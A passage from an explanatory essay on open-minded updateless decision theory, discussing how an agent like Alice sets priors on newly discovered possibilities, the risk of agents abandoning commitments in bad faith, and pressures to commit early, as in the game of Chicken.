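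That reply depends heavily on p, which the theory does not provide. If Alice divides her prior equally between the two kinds of counterpart, p is 50% and she gives way. If she considers how stubborn counterparts might come to exist and decides that few would survive, p might be 1% and she holds firm. Reverse Bayesianism would not determine p, because it fixes only the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities. Alice also has to estimate p as if she had not just seen someone hold firm, which is hard to do honestly. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles she should use.

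An agent looking for an excuse could also describe any unwelcome news as a new possibility. The definition partly guards against this, because a discovery matters only if it would have changed the best policy at the start. An agent that owes Omega $100 may realise that the coin could have been a foreign one, but knowing this at the start would not have made paying a worse policy.

This protects against honest confusion better than against bad faith. Alice's counterpart can predict her perfectly, but most real negotiators cannot check whether a discovery is genuine. An agent can also abandon a commitment in more situations than the negotiation suggests. In a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of the three original authors explains that an agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how priors should be set. It could then abandon a commitment without encountering anything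 new, and without any flag.

Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons why an open-minded agent might want to stop reconsidering its policy. Reconsidering takes computing power, it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, and others may respond better to a policy that cannot change. For example, a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which can make it a more convincing threat or promise.

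An agent that refuses to revise its policy faces the original problem again, and sometimes has no instructions at all, such as when it discovers that the action it committed to is impossible. The risk is greatest for agents that commit early. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, so each driver has a reason to commit before the other does. Macé and colleagues worry that the first highly capable AI systems could face the same pressure and commit before they have thought of the possibilities that matter most.
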